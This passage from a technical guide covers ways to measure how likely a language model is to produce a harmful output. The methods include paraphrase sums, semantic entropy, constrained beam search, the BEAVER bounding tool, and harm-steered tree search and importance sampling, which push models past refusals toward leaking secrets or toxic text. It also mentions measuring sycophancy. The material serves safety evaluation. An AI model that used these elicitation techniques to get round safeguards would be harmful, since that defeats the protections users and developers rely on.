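Most paraphrases differ from the original much more than a near-copy with five of its 50 tokens changed. A paraphrase can reorder the sentences and change the grammar and nearly all the words. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) gives the simple pair "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents", and a longer answer can be reworded in many such ways. The near-copy totals leave out almost all of this variation.

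Exact scoring also suits memorized text well, because the model tends to stay close to one wording. The undercount is probably larger for a harmful answer that a model composes from general knowledge, though the near-verbatim study didn't measure this.

But some small edits change the meaning. OLMo 2 13B continued a passage about the Academy Awards with "Award Committee" where the original has "Executive Committee". The continuation counts as a near-copy because it differs by a single edit, but it names a different body. In the spare-key example, replacing "blue" with "red" sends the listener to the wrong pot. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) points out that even a change of punctuation can change the meaning of a very short utterance.

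The number of edits is a reasonable rule for identifying copied text but a poor one for harm, because it excludes harmful answers in different words and includes near-copies that a crucial error makes harmless. If a researcher added up the probabilities of all near-copies of a harmful string, the sum might exceed the total probability of harm and so no longer be a lower bound on it.

### When one string is nearly enough

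The probability of a single string is a good measure of the total probability of harm when almost no other wording would cause that harm. A password is the clearest example, because changing one character makes it useless. The text around the password can still vary, so the measure works best when the prompt asks for the password and nothing else.

Many names have several forms, and the model may give a full name, a surname or a nickname. A researcher who scores only a rare form, such as "U.S. of A." for the United States, will get a misleadingly low probability. Scoring a short list of the common forms usually solves this. Phone numbers and dates need the same treatment because they can be written in different formats.

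The exact string is the right target for showing that a model has memorized a passage, as Cooper and colleagues did in their study of books. But a publisher worried that a model will output copies of a novel would also object to a version with one corrected typo, so an estimate of that risk should include near-copies.

A multiple-choice format can have the same effect as a fixed wording. When the prompt lists options by letter, the letters receive nearly all the probability, as they did in Wiegreffe and colleagues' tests, so the probability of one letter is almost the total probability of that choice.

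A share of 50% makes the score too low by a factor of two. This error matters little if the score is a thousand times below the acceptable level, but a great deal if the score is just under it.

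## Building and summing a set of paraphrases

When a single string accounts for a small share of the total harmful probability, a researcher can score many wordings of the same answer and add up their probabilities. The sum is a tighter lower bound on the total than any one score. With a sample of harmful answers from the model, the researcher can also use the sum to estimate the total. Most of the work is deciding which strings to include and making sure that no run of the model is counted twice.

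### Writing the equivalence rule

Researchers should set the rule for which completions count before they collect candidates, because they may be tempted to adjust it once they have seen the scores. For the spare key, a completion might count if someone who read the question and the answer would know to look under the blue flower pot. This rule includes "It's beneath the flower pot, the blue one" and excludes "It's under a flower pot" if the garden has several. It also includes "I can't tell you that it's under the blue flower pot", which is phrased as a refusal but reveals the location.

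A common general-purpose rule is mutual entailment, which counts two sentences as having the same meaning if each follows from the other. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) applies the rule to the question and answer together, because "Paris" implies a full statement only when read as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" A small language model performs the test by labelling pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. Compared with hand labels for 300 answers, its accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

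Mutual entailment is often too strict for harmful answers. "Under the blue flower pot, next to the gate" implies "Under the blue flower pot", but the reverse doesn't hold because the shorter answer omits the gate. The two therefore fail the test, even though both reveal where the key is. A one-way test works better here. It counts a completion if the completion and the question together imply the secret. Because this test compares every completion with the same statement, it also avoids chains in which A matches B and B matches C but A doesn't match C.

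Judging long instructions requires a list of criteria. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, point out that equivalence is hard to apply to passages whose many claims may agree only in part. For biographies, they split the text into single claims and tested each one. A rule for harmful instructions can similarly specify the steps and quantities that an answer must get right, and a judge model can check them one by one. Two different procedures can lead to the same harm though neither entails the other, so the harmful class may need to include both.

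### Gathering candidates

The easiest way to build the set is to have a paraphrasing model reword the target string a few hundred times. Its phrasing differs from that of the model under test, so the list may fill up with sentences like "One can locate the key beneath the blue planter", which the model under test would hardly ever produce. The list will probably also miss patterns typical of the model under test, such as restating the question before answering it.

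Templates with interchangeable parts are more systematic. Six openings, three prepositions and four names for the pot make 72 strings. But a template can't produce anything outside its grammar, so an answer that mentions the pot before the key needs its own template. Some combinations will also be so awkward that they have almost no probability.

Another option is to sample from a less restricted version of the model, such as the base model or a version trained to help without refusing, like the one that wrote the queries for Jones and colleagues. Since safety training mostly changes the first few tokens, the rest of such an answer may be close to what the restricted model would write. The openings are less reliable because a model that never refuses is unlikely to apologize before revealing the secret, so its samples will miss answers that begin with an apology.

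The model under test can also supply candidates. A researcher can start its answer with "It's", "The key" or "Sure," and collect the likely continuations, or use an automated search. The model tends to give these strings high probability, but they depend on which openings the researcher thought to try. For example, starting with "The key" won't uncover that the model sometimes leaks the secret in a rhyme.

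Pooling the sources helps because they miss different paraphrases. The length of the list still limits how much of the total probability it can cover, however good the candidates are. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) points out that no list of n strings can have a higher total probability than the n most probable strings.

### Filtering and removing overlaps

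Every candidate has to pass the rule, including those from templates, because a paraphrasing model may change "under" to "behind" and a template may combine phrases that describe the wrong pot. Doubtful cases should stay off the list, since including a harmless string can push the sum above the true total, while omitting a valid wording only lowers it. A few strings usually account for most of the sum, so reading the 20 highest-scoring ones by hand will catch the errors that affect it most.

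The program then removes duplicate token sequences. Two entries with the same text but different tokens can both stay, because a single run can produce only one of them.

Overlaps are easier to miss. If each score is the probability that the output begins with a given string, the 0.000346 for "Under the blue flower pot" already includes every run that continues with "by the back door", and adding the longer string's probability would count those runs twice. To prevent this, the program can sort the token sequences in dictionary order, which puts each sequence's extensions directly after it, then keep the shorter sequence and skip its extensions.

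Keeping the shorter string assumes that every continuation still satisfies the rule. "Under the blue flower pot" could continue with "is the first place a burglar would look, so it isn't there". If such continuations are likely enough to matter, the researcher can add an end token to every string and score complete answers instead. Complete answers never overlap, but their sum will be lower because it leaves out longer answers that reveal the secret.

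### Scoring and adding

All the strings follow the same prompt, so the program can process the prompt once and store the network's intermediate results. With a 1,000-token prompt and 500 targets of 20 tokens each, separate passes would process 510,000 tokens. Storing the results reduces this to 11,000. Targets that begin with the same words can also share the results for those words, so templates take especially little compute to score.

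Each pass returns a log-probability, and exponentiating a very low one may give zero. The program therefore adds the probabilities with the log-sum-exp formula, where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and m is the highest of them:

ln(sum) = m + ln(exp(s₁ − m) + … + exp(sₙ − m))

If three long strings have log-probabilities of −138.6, −140 and −141, their probabilities would each round to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Subtracting the highest log-probability from all three before exponentiating gives exp(0) + exp(−1.4) + exp(−2.4), or about 1.337. The log of that is 0.29, and adding back −138.6 gives −138.31 as the log of the summed probability.

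Here is a short list for the spare key, again with invented probabilities:

| Completion begins with | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| It's under the blue flower pot | 0.0011 |
| The key is under the blue flower pot | 0.0008 |
| Sure, it's under the blue flower pot | 0.0006 |
| Under the blue flower pot | 0.000346 |
| Beneath the blue flower pot | 0.00002 |
| Sum | 0.00287 |

The sum is about eight times the probability of the original string. If the total harmful probability is 0.01, as assumed earlier, the list accounts for 29% of it.

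The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of the harmful class because the strings are mutually exclusive and all belong to that class. It has to use plain string probabilities from a single decoding scheme. Length-normalised values don't work because six strings with a per-token average of 0.20 would add up to 1.2, and a probability can't exceed 1.

### Sums and averages

Researchers also summarize the scores of a list by their maximum, their mean or the mean of their logs. The table shows how adding a sixth, very unnatural wording with a probability of 10⁻¹² changes each summary.

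| Summary | Five strings | Six strings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.00287 | 0.00287 |
| Maximum | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Mean | 0.00057 | 0.00048 |
| Mean log-probability, exponentiated | 0.00033 | 0.000012 |

The sum is the probability that the model produces any string on the list, so adding a paraphrase with negligible probability barely changes it. The maximum is the probability of the most likely string on the list. Both are lower bounds on the total probability of the harmful completion across all wordings, but the maximum is a weaker bound.

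The mean probability describes the average string on the list, so it depends on how many poor paraphrases the researcher included. The mean log-probability is even more sensitive to them. In this example, one bad paraphrase lowers its exponentiated value by a factor of 26. The mean log-probability measures how well the model predicts a typical listed wording, which can be useful for comparing two models on the same list. The truth ratio, a measure from unlearning research, also uses averages over paraphrases. None of these averages measures how often harm will occur.

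### A flat curve with most of the probability missing

A researcher who plots the running sum against the number of strings, and stops adding strings when the curve levels off, may still be missing much of the probability. Results from machine translation show this. The probabilities of all possible outputs there add up to one, so the amount a list has missed is one minus the list's sum.

*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that a beam search with five candidates covered 14.6% of a translation model's probability. Increasing the beam to 200 raised this to only 22.4%, and 10,000 random samples covered no more than 24.9%. Someone who saw coverage growing this slowly might have concluded that the set was nearly complete, when about three quarters of the probability was still missing.

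*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. The distinct translations together accounted for between 16.4% and 57.8% of the probability on average, depending on the languages. For 37% of the sentences translated from English into German, all 1,000 samples were different.

The total probability of a harmful class is unknown, so the plot can't show how much of it the list is missing. For example, a list of 1,000 strings might sum to 4 × 10⁻⁷, with 50 of them accounting for nearly all of it. If there were a hundred million other wordings with an average probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, their combined probability would be more than 30 times that of the list, but scoring a thousand of them would raise the sum by only 0.03%.

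The curve can also flatten because the source of candidates is producing few new ones. For example, a paraphrasing model may produce mostly duplicates after several hundred rewordings of one sentence.

### Adding probabilities within a meaning

The best-known method for summing the probabilities of strings that share a meaning comes from research on hallucination. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which measures a model's uncertainty over meanings instead of strings. Entropy over strings is a poor guide to whether a model is unsure of its answer, because a model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" looks uncertain although it always gives the same answer.

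The method samples several answers to a question and groups those that entail each other into clusters. It compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none match. It then adds the string probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy of the totals. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when the three strings are separate, and 0.33 when the first two form one cluster with a probability of 0.9.

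The later study by Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question and found that grouping them by meaning helped identify wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over strings.

The same clustering and addition can be used for harmful answers, but the final numbers usually can't. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities, then rescale the cluster probabilities to add up to one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also rescales over the sampled answers. This works for ranking questions by uncertainty, but it discards the absolute probabilities needed for a risk estimate. For example, if the only two clusters have probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, rescaling turns them into 0.25 and 0.75.

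Kuhn and colleagues considered the full probability of a meaning intractable for free text because computing it requires every possible wording. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) require the estimated probability of each meaning to be at least the total probability of the distinct sampled strings that express it, which is the same lower bound as for a target list. Their estimator combines this constraint with a count of how often each meaning appeared. It needed 59% as many samples as Farquhar and colleagues' method to detect hallucinations equally well.

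### Errors in grouping

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual automatic rules on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average was 0.27 for pairs of a full sentence and a bare name.

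Sentence encoders, which convert each text to a vector and compare the vectors, had the opposite problem. When Hoche and colleagues changed only the key fact in an answer, the two contradictory versions still had a similarity of 0.91. This error is more dangerous for a target list. An encoder would probably rate "Under the red flower pot" as very similar to the real hiding place, whereas an entailment model is more likely to reject valid wordings and make the sum too low.

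Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads each answer together with its question. The encoder improved detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 test settings. But its training treats all correct answers to a question as equivalent, which wouldn't hold for a request that several different procedures could satisfy.

Even an accurate rule can separate answers in a way that doesn't suit the purpose. Asked when a television service was launched, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. Farquhar and colleagues' method treated these as different meanings and wrongly reported uncertainty. For a leaked date of birth, however, that distinction could be what matters.

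### Meanings and wordings that never appear in the sample

Clustering can only group answers that have been sampled. If a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of its runs, ten samples have a 90% chance of containing none. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that semantic entropy estimated from typical sample sizes is too low on average, because the samples miss some meanings. Exact token probabilities don't solve this, because there is no string to score for a meaning that was never sampled.

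Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, compared the number of distinct meanings in small samples of answers with the number in 100 answers to the same question. The count was off by 4.18 on average with five answers and by 1.54 with 50. Their correction, which estimates how much the sample has missed, reduced these errors to 2.86 and 1.14.

Such corrections often start from the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method that ecologists also use when a survey may have missed some species. The missing mass is the probability that the next sample will be something new, as *SENECA* (2026) defines it. The estimate is

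missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If ten answers include two meanings that each appeared once, the estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 20%.

This estimate is of little use for finding a rare harm among refusals. After 1,000 refusals, no meaning has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though a harmful answer could easily have a probability of one in 10,000. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, recommend including the probability of unobserved strings in such methods. With access to token probabilities, we can calculate it as one minus the total probability of the distinct strings already seen, but this doesn't show how much of the remainder is harmful.

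The Good-Turing estimate is more informative within the harmful class, where each exact wording can count as a species. If 180 of 200 harmful samples are wordings that appeared only once, about 90% of the class's probability belongs to wordings outside the sample. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that leaving paraphrases unmerged inflates the estimate, which is a bias when the aim is to find new meanings. But paraphrases have to stay separate when estimating how much of the class's probability a list of exact strings has missed.

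### Estimating the list's share

A sample of harmful answers can also show how much a ready-made list has missed. The fraction of the sample that matches a string on the list estimates the list's share of the total probability of harmful answers. Dividing the list's summed probability by that share gives the total, as it does for a single string.

Suppose the probabilities of the strings on a list sum to 4 × 10⁻⁷, and 6 of 200 harmful samples match one of the strings. The list then covers an estimated 3% of the total harmful probability, so the estimated total is 4 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. With only six matches, the uncertainty is large. A 95% binomial interval for the share runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%, which gives a total between roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.6 × 10⁻⁵. This total is only an estimate, but the sum over the list is still a guaranteed lower bound if the strings meet the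 earlier conditions.

The test for whether a sample matches the list has to agree with how the list was scored. If each score is the probability that the output begins with a listed string, a sample matches when its first tokens are those of a listed string. If each score is the probability that the output equals the string exactly, the end token also has to come right after those tokens.

The correction is valid only if each harmful wording is as likely to appear among the sampled harmful answers as among the deployed model's own. Samples from a less restricted version of the model generally fail this condition. If that version favours plain, direct sentences, 20 of its 200 samples might match the list. The estimated share would then be 10% and the estimated total 4 × 10⁻⁶, less than a third of the figure from the model's own samples. Starting every answer with "Sure, here is" also distorts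 the sample, because it excludes all harmful answers that open differently.

Ordinary sampling from the model meets the condition, but then the correction is hardly worth making. At a total of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, collecting 200 harmful answers takes about 15 million runs. Dividing 200 by 15 million estimates the total directly, with a standard error of about 7%, compared with around 40% for the share estimate from six matches.

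The correction is more useful when harmful samples are available but the number of runs that produced them is unknown. For example, a service might keep the answers to a prompt that its safety filter flagged and delete the rest. The correction could use 200 flagged answers, provided the filter catches all wordings equally well. A filter that searches for the phrase "flower pot" would over-represent the wordings most likely to be on the list, which makes the share too high and the total too low. Reweighted samples from another distribution can also work.

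The list and the samples should be independent. If the researcher builds the list from the same 200 answers, every answer matches and the share comes out as 100%. To avoid this, the researcher can split the answers, drawing candidates from one half and measuring the share on the other.

More harmful samples make the estimate more precise. At a share of 3%, it takes 100 matches, or around 3,300 harmful samples, to get a standard error of about 10%. A better list can give nearly the same precision with far fewer samples. If better candidates raise the share to 30%, 200 samples should give about 60 matches and a standard error of 11%.

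If none of the 200 samples match, the calculation would divide by zero, but the researcher can still set a lower limit on the total. With a share of s, the chance of no matches is (1 − s)²⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once s exceeds about 1.5%. So, with 95% confidence, the share is at most 1.5% and the total is at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 70 times the sum over the list. Zero matches give no upper limit on the total, because the share could be arbitrarily small.

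## Searching and sampling for the completions a list misses

A hand-made list contains only the wordings that someone thought to include. Sampling and search take candidates from the model's own distribution, so they can find others, such as a secret leaked in a rhyme or after an apology. Some of these methods bound the total harmful probability and others estimate it. All need a judge or some other rule to decide which completions are harmful.

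### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to run the model on the prompt many times, have a judge read every answer, and report the fraction that are harmful. It doesn't use token probabilities, so it works with any hosted model, and it counts every wording that the judge recognizes as harmful. The drawback is that it needs many runs.

Detecting a harmful class with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 draws, and reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000, according to the figures from Cooper and colleagues given earlier. At that probability, 100,000 draws would contain around 100 harmful answers, and the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number, or 10%. If 10,000 draws contained exactly the expected ten, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, would run from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

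If none of n draws is harmful, the same interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7 ÷ n. Ruling out a probability above one in a million therefore takes about 3.7 million harmless draws. The lower end stays at zero until the first harmful answer appears, and then the whole interval jumps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1, and the interval changed abruptly.

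Each sample can provide more information when the token probabilities are available. Wadhwa and colleagues use a sampling baseline that judges each distinct answer once and adds its exact string probability to a harmful or a harmless total. The harmful total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, like the sum over a list, and one minus the harmless total is a guaranteed upper bound. But a repeated answer adds nothing to either total, and long answers have such low probabilities that they barely change the bounds.

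### Constrained beam search

Beam search avoids repeats by extending several partial outputs side by side and keeping only the most probable ones. Cooper and colleagues adapted it in March 2026 to compute the near-copy totals described earlier. Their method, decoding-constrained beam search, takes a prompt, a 50-token target passage and a decoding scheme, in this case top-k with k = 40. It has five steps:

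1. Run the model on the prompt and keep the 20 most probable first tokens as 20 partial outputs.
2. Extend each partial output by each of its 40 most probable next tokens, which gives 800 candidates.
3. Rescale each set of 40 token probabilities to add up to one, and multiply each into the probability of its partial output.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and return to step 2, until the outputs are one token short of full length.
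5. At the last token, keep all 800 candidates, select those within five edits of the target and add up their probabilities.

The sum is a lower bound on the total probability of near-copies, and it takes about as much compute as sampling 20 answers. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, the bound was about 0.01, or 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. At that probability, 20 samples would usually contain no near-copy.

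The program can also stop early if the most probable partial output has a probability below the extraction threshold divided by 800. A string's probability never rises as it gets longer, so the final outputs' combined probability then can't reach the threshold. For a threshold of 0.001, the cutoff is 1.25 × 10⁻⁶.

Keeping only 20 candidates works for memorized text because nearly every token in a memorized continuation is one of the model's top choices. Cooper and colleagues show that a 50-token string with a probability of at least 0.001 can depart from the most probable token at no more than nine positions, and can use a token from outside the top ten at no more than two. Such a string is unlikely to drop out of the best 20. Beam search tends to return many slight variations of one text, which is usually a weakness but is useful for totaling the probability of near-copies.

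A second version of the search drops any partial output that can no longer end within five edits of the target, which leaves room for others that can. If only substitutions count as edits, the program can count mismatches, since their number never falls. If insertions and deletions also count, a later edit can realign the two texts, so the program has to track each partial output's distance from target prefixes of several lengths. The second version also gives an upper bound by adding the probability of every viable candidate it discarded for lack of room, but the bound is often loose.

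This kind of search may drop a harmful answer from a safety-trained model. In the spare-key example, the opening "Under the" has a probability of 0.0008. If 20 two-token openings of refusals are more probable, the program drops "Under the" at the second token. It may then finish with 800 refusals and a lower bound of zero.

The edit test doesn't work for harmful answers either. A judge would have to read the final outputs, and no simple calculation shows whether a partial answer could still become harmful. The published algorithm also discards outputs that end before the fiftieth token, and a version for harmful answers would have to keep them. To get past the refusals, a researcher could run separate searches after openings such as "It's" and "The key" and multiply each result by the probability of its opening. The result would again depend on which openings the researcher thought of.

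### BEAVER

Plain beam search doesn't track the probability it discards. BEAVER, which Wadhwa and colleagues released in December 2025, accounts for all of it, so it can bound the probability of harm from above as well as below. Its inputs are a prompt, a model with readable next-token probabilities and a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

The program builds a tree of partial outputs. The root is the empty output, each branch adds a token, and the probability of a node is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. At each step the program picks the most probable unresolved leaf. If the leaf is a complete answer, the judge labels it harmful or harmless. Otherwise the program runs the model once on the partial output and adds a leaf for every possible next token. The probabilities of the leaves always add up to one, so the unresolved probability is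 one minus the total probability of the labelled leaves.

Wadhwa and colleagues report the probability that an answer satisfies a property, such as being free of toxic language. The lower bound on this probability is the harmless part, and the upper bound is the harmless part plus the unresolved part. Subtracting the upper bound from one gives the lower bound on the probability of harm, and subtracting the lower bound from one gives the upper bound.

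Here is the spare-key example with three leaves:

| Leaf | Probability | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Sorry, I can't share that", then the end token | 0.30 | Harmless |
| "It's under the blue flower pot" | 0.0011 | Harmful, whatever follows |
| All other outputs, treated as one leaf | 0.6989 | Unresolved |

The probability that the model keeps the secret is between 0.30 and 0.30 + 0.6989 = 0.9989, so the probability of a leak is between 1 − 0.9989 = 0.0011 and 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If the program then finds that refusals account for 0.65 of the 0.6989 that was unresolved, the upper bound on a leak falls to 0.05 and the lower bound stays at 0.0011.

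The second leaf isn't a complete answer, and labelling it early is valid only if no continuation can undo the harm. When this condition holds, early labelling can help a lot. Wadhwa and colleagues describe a toy model that answers with shell commands, some of which count as harmful. Labelling the harmful commands as soon as they appear raises the lower bound on the probability of harm from 0.09 to 0.17 and saves three of the eight model runs.

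The program stops when every unresolved leaf has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when it reaches a limit on model runs. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion reaches a given tolerance in fewer runs.

They tested BEAVER on five open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. There were three tasks of 300 prompts each, and every prompt included a system prompt that encouraged the harm:

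| Task | Judge | Longest answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaking an e-mail address from the Enron collection | A list of 3,294 addresses | 16 tokens |
| Continuing C or C++ code just before an insecure line | A set of code-checking rules | 32 tokens |
| Finishing the start of a toxic sentence | A toxicity classifier | 32 tokens |

A prompt counted as risky if the bounds proved that the probability of harm was above 10%. On the toxicity task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling baseline, with less than a quarter as many model runs. For Gemma 3 12B, it certified 281 of the 300 prompts, compared with 52 for sampling. On the code task, it certified 1.2 times as many. On the e-mail task, the two methods gave nearly the same results, but sampling took 13 times as many runs.

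The figure of 7.6 is for a baseline that must also prove its result by adding up exact probabilities. An ordinary confidence interval would be a stronger baseline. For Gemma 3 12B, the average probability of a toxic answer was at least 68%. If 14 of 20 sampled answers to a prompt were toxic, the 95% interval would start at 46%, far above the 10% threshold. Sampling twenty 32-token answers takes 640 model runs, while BEAVER used 595 on average. For prompts this risky, BEAVER gives a certain result but saves little computation.

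BEAVER is much less useful for showing that a risk is very small. With Qwen3-4B, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance took five to seven times as many model runs. On the code task, the gap between the bounds still averaged 0.15 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, after about 6,100 runs per prompt. The program also prunes unlikely tokens to keep the tree manageable, and counts their probability as unresolved. In the main tests, this pruned probability averaged about 0.02 on the code and toxicity tasks, so the upper bound on harm couldn't come near one in a million.

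Varied wording also makes it hard to certify harmless answers as safe. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 301 reasoning texts in which a Qwen reasoning model decided to refuse a toxic request, and computed bounds for the answer that followed each. They could certify the answer as safe in only one case, because the refusals could be phrased in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

### Steering the search toward harm

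When harm is rare, a search that always expands the most probable partial output spends most of its time on refusals. Nazeri and colleagues use a tree search that favours partial outputs likely to become harmful. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They then average the tested network's internal activations over each group and take the difference between the averages as a direction associated with harm. The program scores each partial output by its probability and by how closely its activations align with that direction, then expands the one with the highest score.

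Whenever the judge flags a partial output as harmful, the program adds its probability to the lower bound and stops extending that output. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound remains valid because it sums only the exact probabilities of flagged outputs. The method assumes that a harmful partial output stays harmful whatever follows. This is true of a leaked secret but not of an answer that repeats a dangerous claim to refute it.

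In a test on Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of about 1,000 tokens, plain sampling found no harmful answers and gave an interval from 0 to 0.052 for their probability. The search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷. For a different request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the lower bound was between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These results prove that each model can produce an answer the judge would flag, but the actual risk remains very uncertain. In the Llama test, the true probability could be 100,000 times the lower bound. In three of the four experiments, the judge was only a list of three keywords, so it would flag even a warning that mentioned one of them.

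Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of this search with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget. Their implementation certified fewer prompts as risky, for example 20 against BEAVER's 47 for Gemma 3 12B on toxicity. But the comparison covered harm with a probability above 10%, which is easy to find among the most probable outputs, so it doesn't show which search would find more of a harm that occurs once in a million answers.

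### The jailbreak oracle problem

In 2025, researchers posed the jailbreak oracle problem, which is to determine whether any harmful response in the same tree has a likelihood above a chosen threshold, given a model, a prompt and a decoding scheme.

The answer depends only on the most probable harmful response, not on the total probability of all harmful responses. In the earlier example of 1,000 wordings with a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, the answer is no at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, although the total is 10⁻³. If the answer is yes, the total is at least the probability of the response that the search found.

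For a high threshold, a tree search can settle the question with certainty. An answer can't be more probable than any of its beginnings, so the program can ignore every partial output below the threshold. Wadhwa and colleagues note in a proof that fewer than 1/threshold partial outputs of a given length can be above the threshold, because their probabilities add up to at most one. With 32-token answers and a threshold of 0.001, the search needs fewer than 32,000 model runs. At a threshold of 10⁻⁹, it could need 32 billion. A practical search at such a low threshold has to skip most of the tree, so a harmful response may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

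### Importance sampling

Tree searches add up the probabilities of harmful strings one at a time, so they make little progress if the harmful class consists of millions of improbable wordings. Importance sampling estimates their total probability from a sample. It draws answers from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the model under test, and then corrects for the difference.

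Write p(y) for the probability of an answer y under the model being tested and q(y) for its probability under the proposal. Each harmful answer in the sample gets the weight

w(y) = p(y) ÷ q(y)

The estimate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the total number of draws. Both probabilities in each weight are for the complete answer, including its end token, and teacher forcing computes them exactly.

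The correction works because the proposal generates a harmful answer y with probability q(y) and each such draw counts for p(y) ÷ q(y), so y contributes p(y) per draw on average. Over all harmful answers, these contributions add up to the total harmful probability. The proposal must give a positive probability to every harmful answer that the tested model can produce.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers sampled from a proposal reveal where the spare key is, and the weights of those 500 average 0.02. The estimated probability of a leak is then 500 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01. Plain sampling would have produced only about ten leaks in 1,000 draws, so the proposal gives a much more precise estimate if the weights don't vary too much.

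An ideal proposal would produce only harmful answers, each in proportion to its probability under the tested model. Every weight would then equal the total harmful probability, so a single draw would give that total exactly. Nobody can construct this proposal, but it is the standard for judging others.

Angell and colleagues approximate it with activation steering. They find a direction associated with harm in much the same way as Nazeri and colleagues and add it to the model's activations while it writes. Increasing the steering strength produces more harmful answers, but it also moves their wording away from what the original model would write, which makes the weights more uneven.

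Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the original model. The first mixes the next-token probabilities of the steered and original models at every position. The second switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens. After that, p and q give every token the same probability, so only the opening tokens affect the weight. This suits safety-trained models because they differ from their base versions mainly in the first few tokens.

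To choose the settings, Angell and colleagues drew answers with random combinations of strength, mixture and switching point. They picked the combination that gave the harmful answers the highest weighted average log-probability. They made this choice using a tenth of their 313 harmful requests, then used the same proposal for all 313.

For each of five chat models, the paper compares estimates from 1,000 proposal draws per request with estimates from 10,000 ordinary draws, and most of them agree. It reports that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 proposal draws can be enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. With 500 ordinary draws, the chance of seeing such an event even once would be only 5%.

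They also applied the method to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, with 20 harmless but leading questions for each. On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

Because estimation took less computation, Angell and colleagues could study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, and some of these changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³. They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict how likely it was that at least one of the rest would exceed a given probability of harm, and the predictions were close. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could therefore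 use the estimated probability of any harmful response, however it is worded, instead of the probability of one target sentence.

The smallest of these estimates have not been confirmed. Ten thousand ordinary draws are too few to check a probability of 10⁻⁷, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those draws gave a harmful answer.

Importance sampling can be badly wrong if the proposal rarely produces wordings that are much more likely under the tested model. Suppose the total probability is 0.01 and half of it comes from answers that apologize before revealing the secret, but the proposal writes such answers only once in a million draws. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will be about 0.005. If one does appear, its weight will be around 0.005 ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 5,000, and the estimate will be about 5, which is impossible for a probability. The average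 over a huge number of repetitions is correct, but almost every individual estimate is too low. A very large weight is a warning sign, but usually no apologetic answer appears, and the sample then contains no sign of the error.

Judge errors can also have a large effect. A refusal usually has a high weight, because the tested model refuses more often than the proposal does. If it refuses twice as often, refusals have an average weight of about 2. One refusal misjudged as harmful among 1,000 draws then adds about 0.002 to the estimate, which is 200 times a true total of 10⁻⁵. The highest-weight answers that the judge labeled harmful are therefore worth reading by hand.

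Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this version of the method on a closed model. For models that reason before answering, Angell and colleagues suggest computing each sample's weight from the reasoning and the answer together and having the judge read only the answer, but they haven't tested this.

### A lower bound from a proposal

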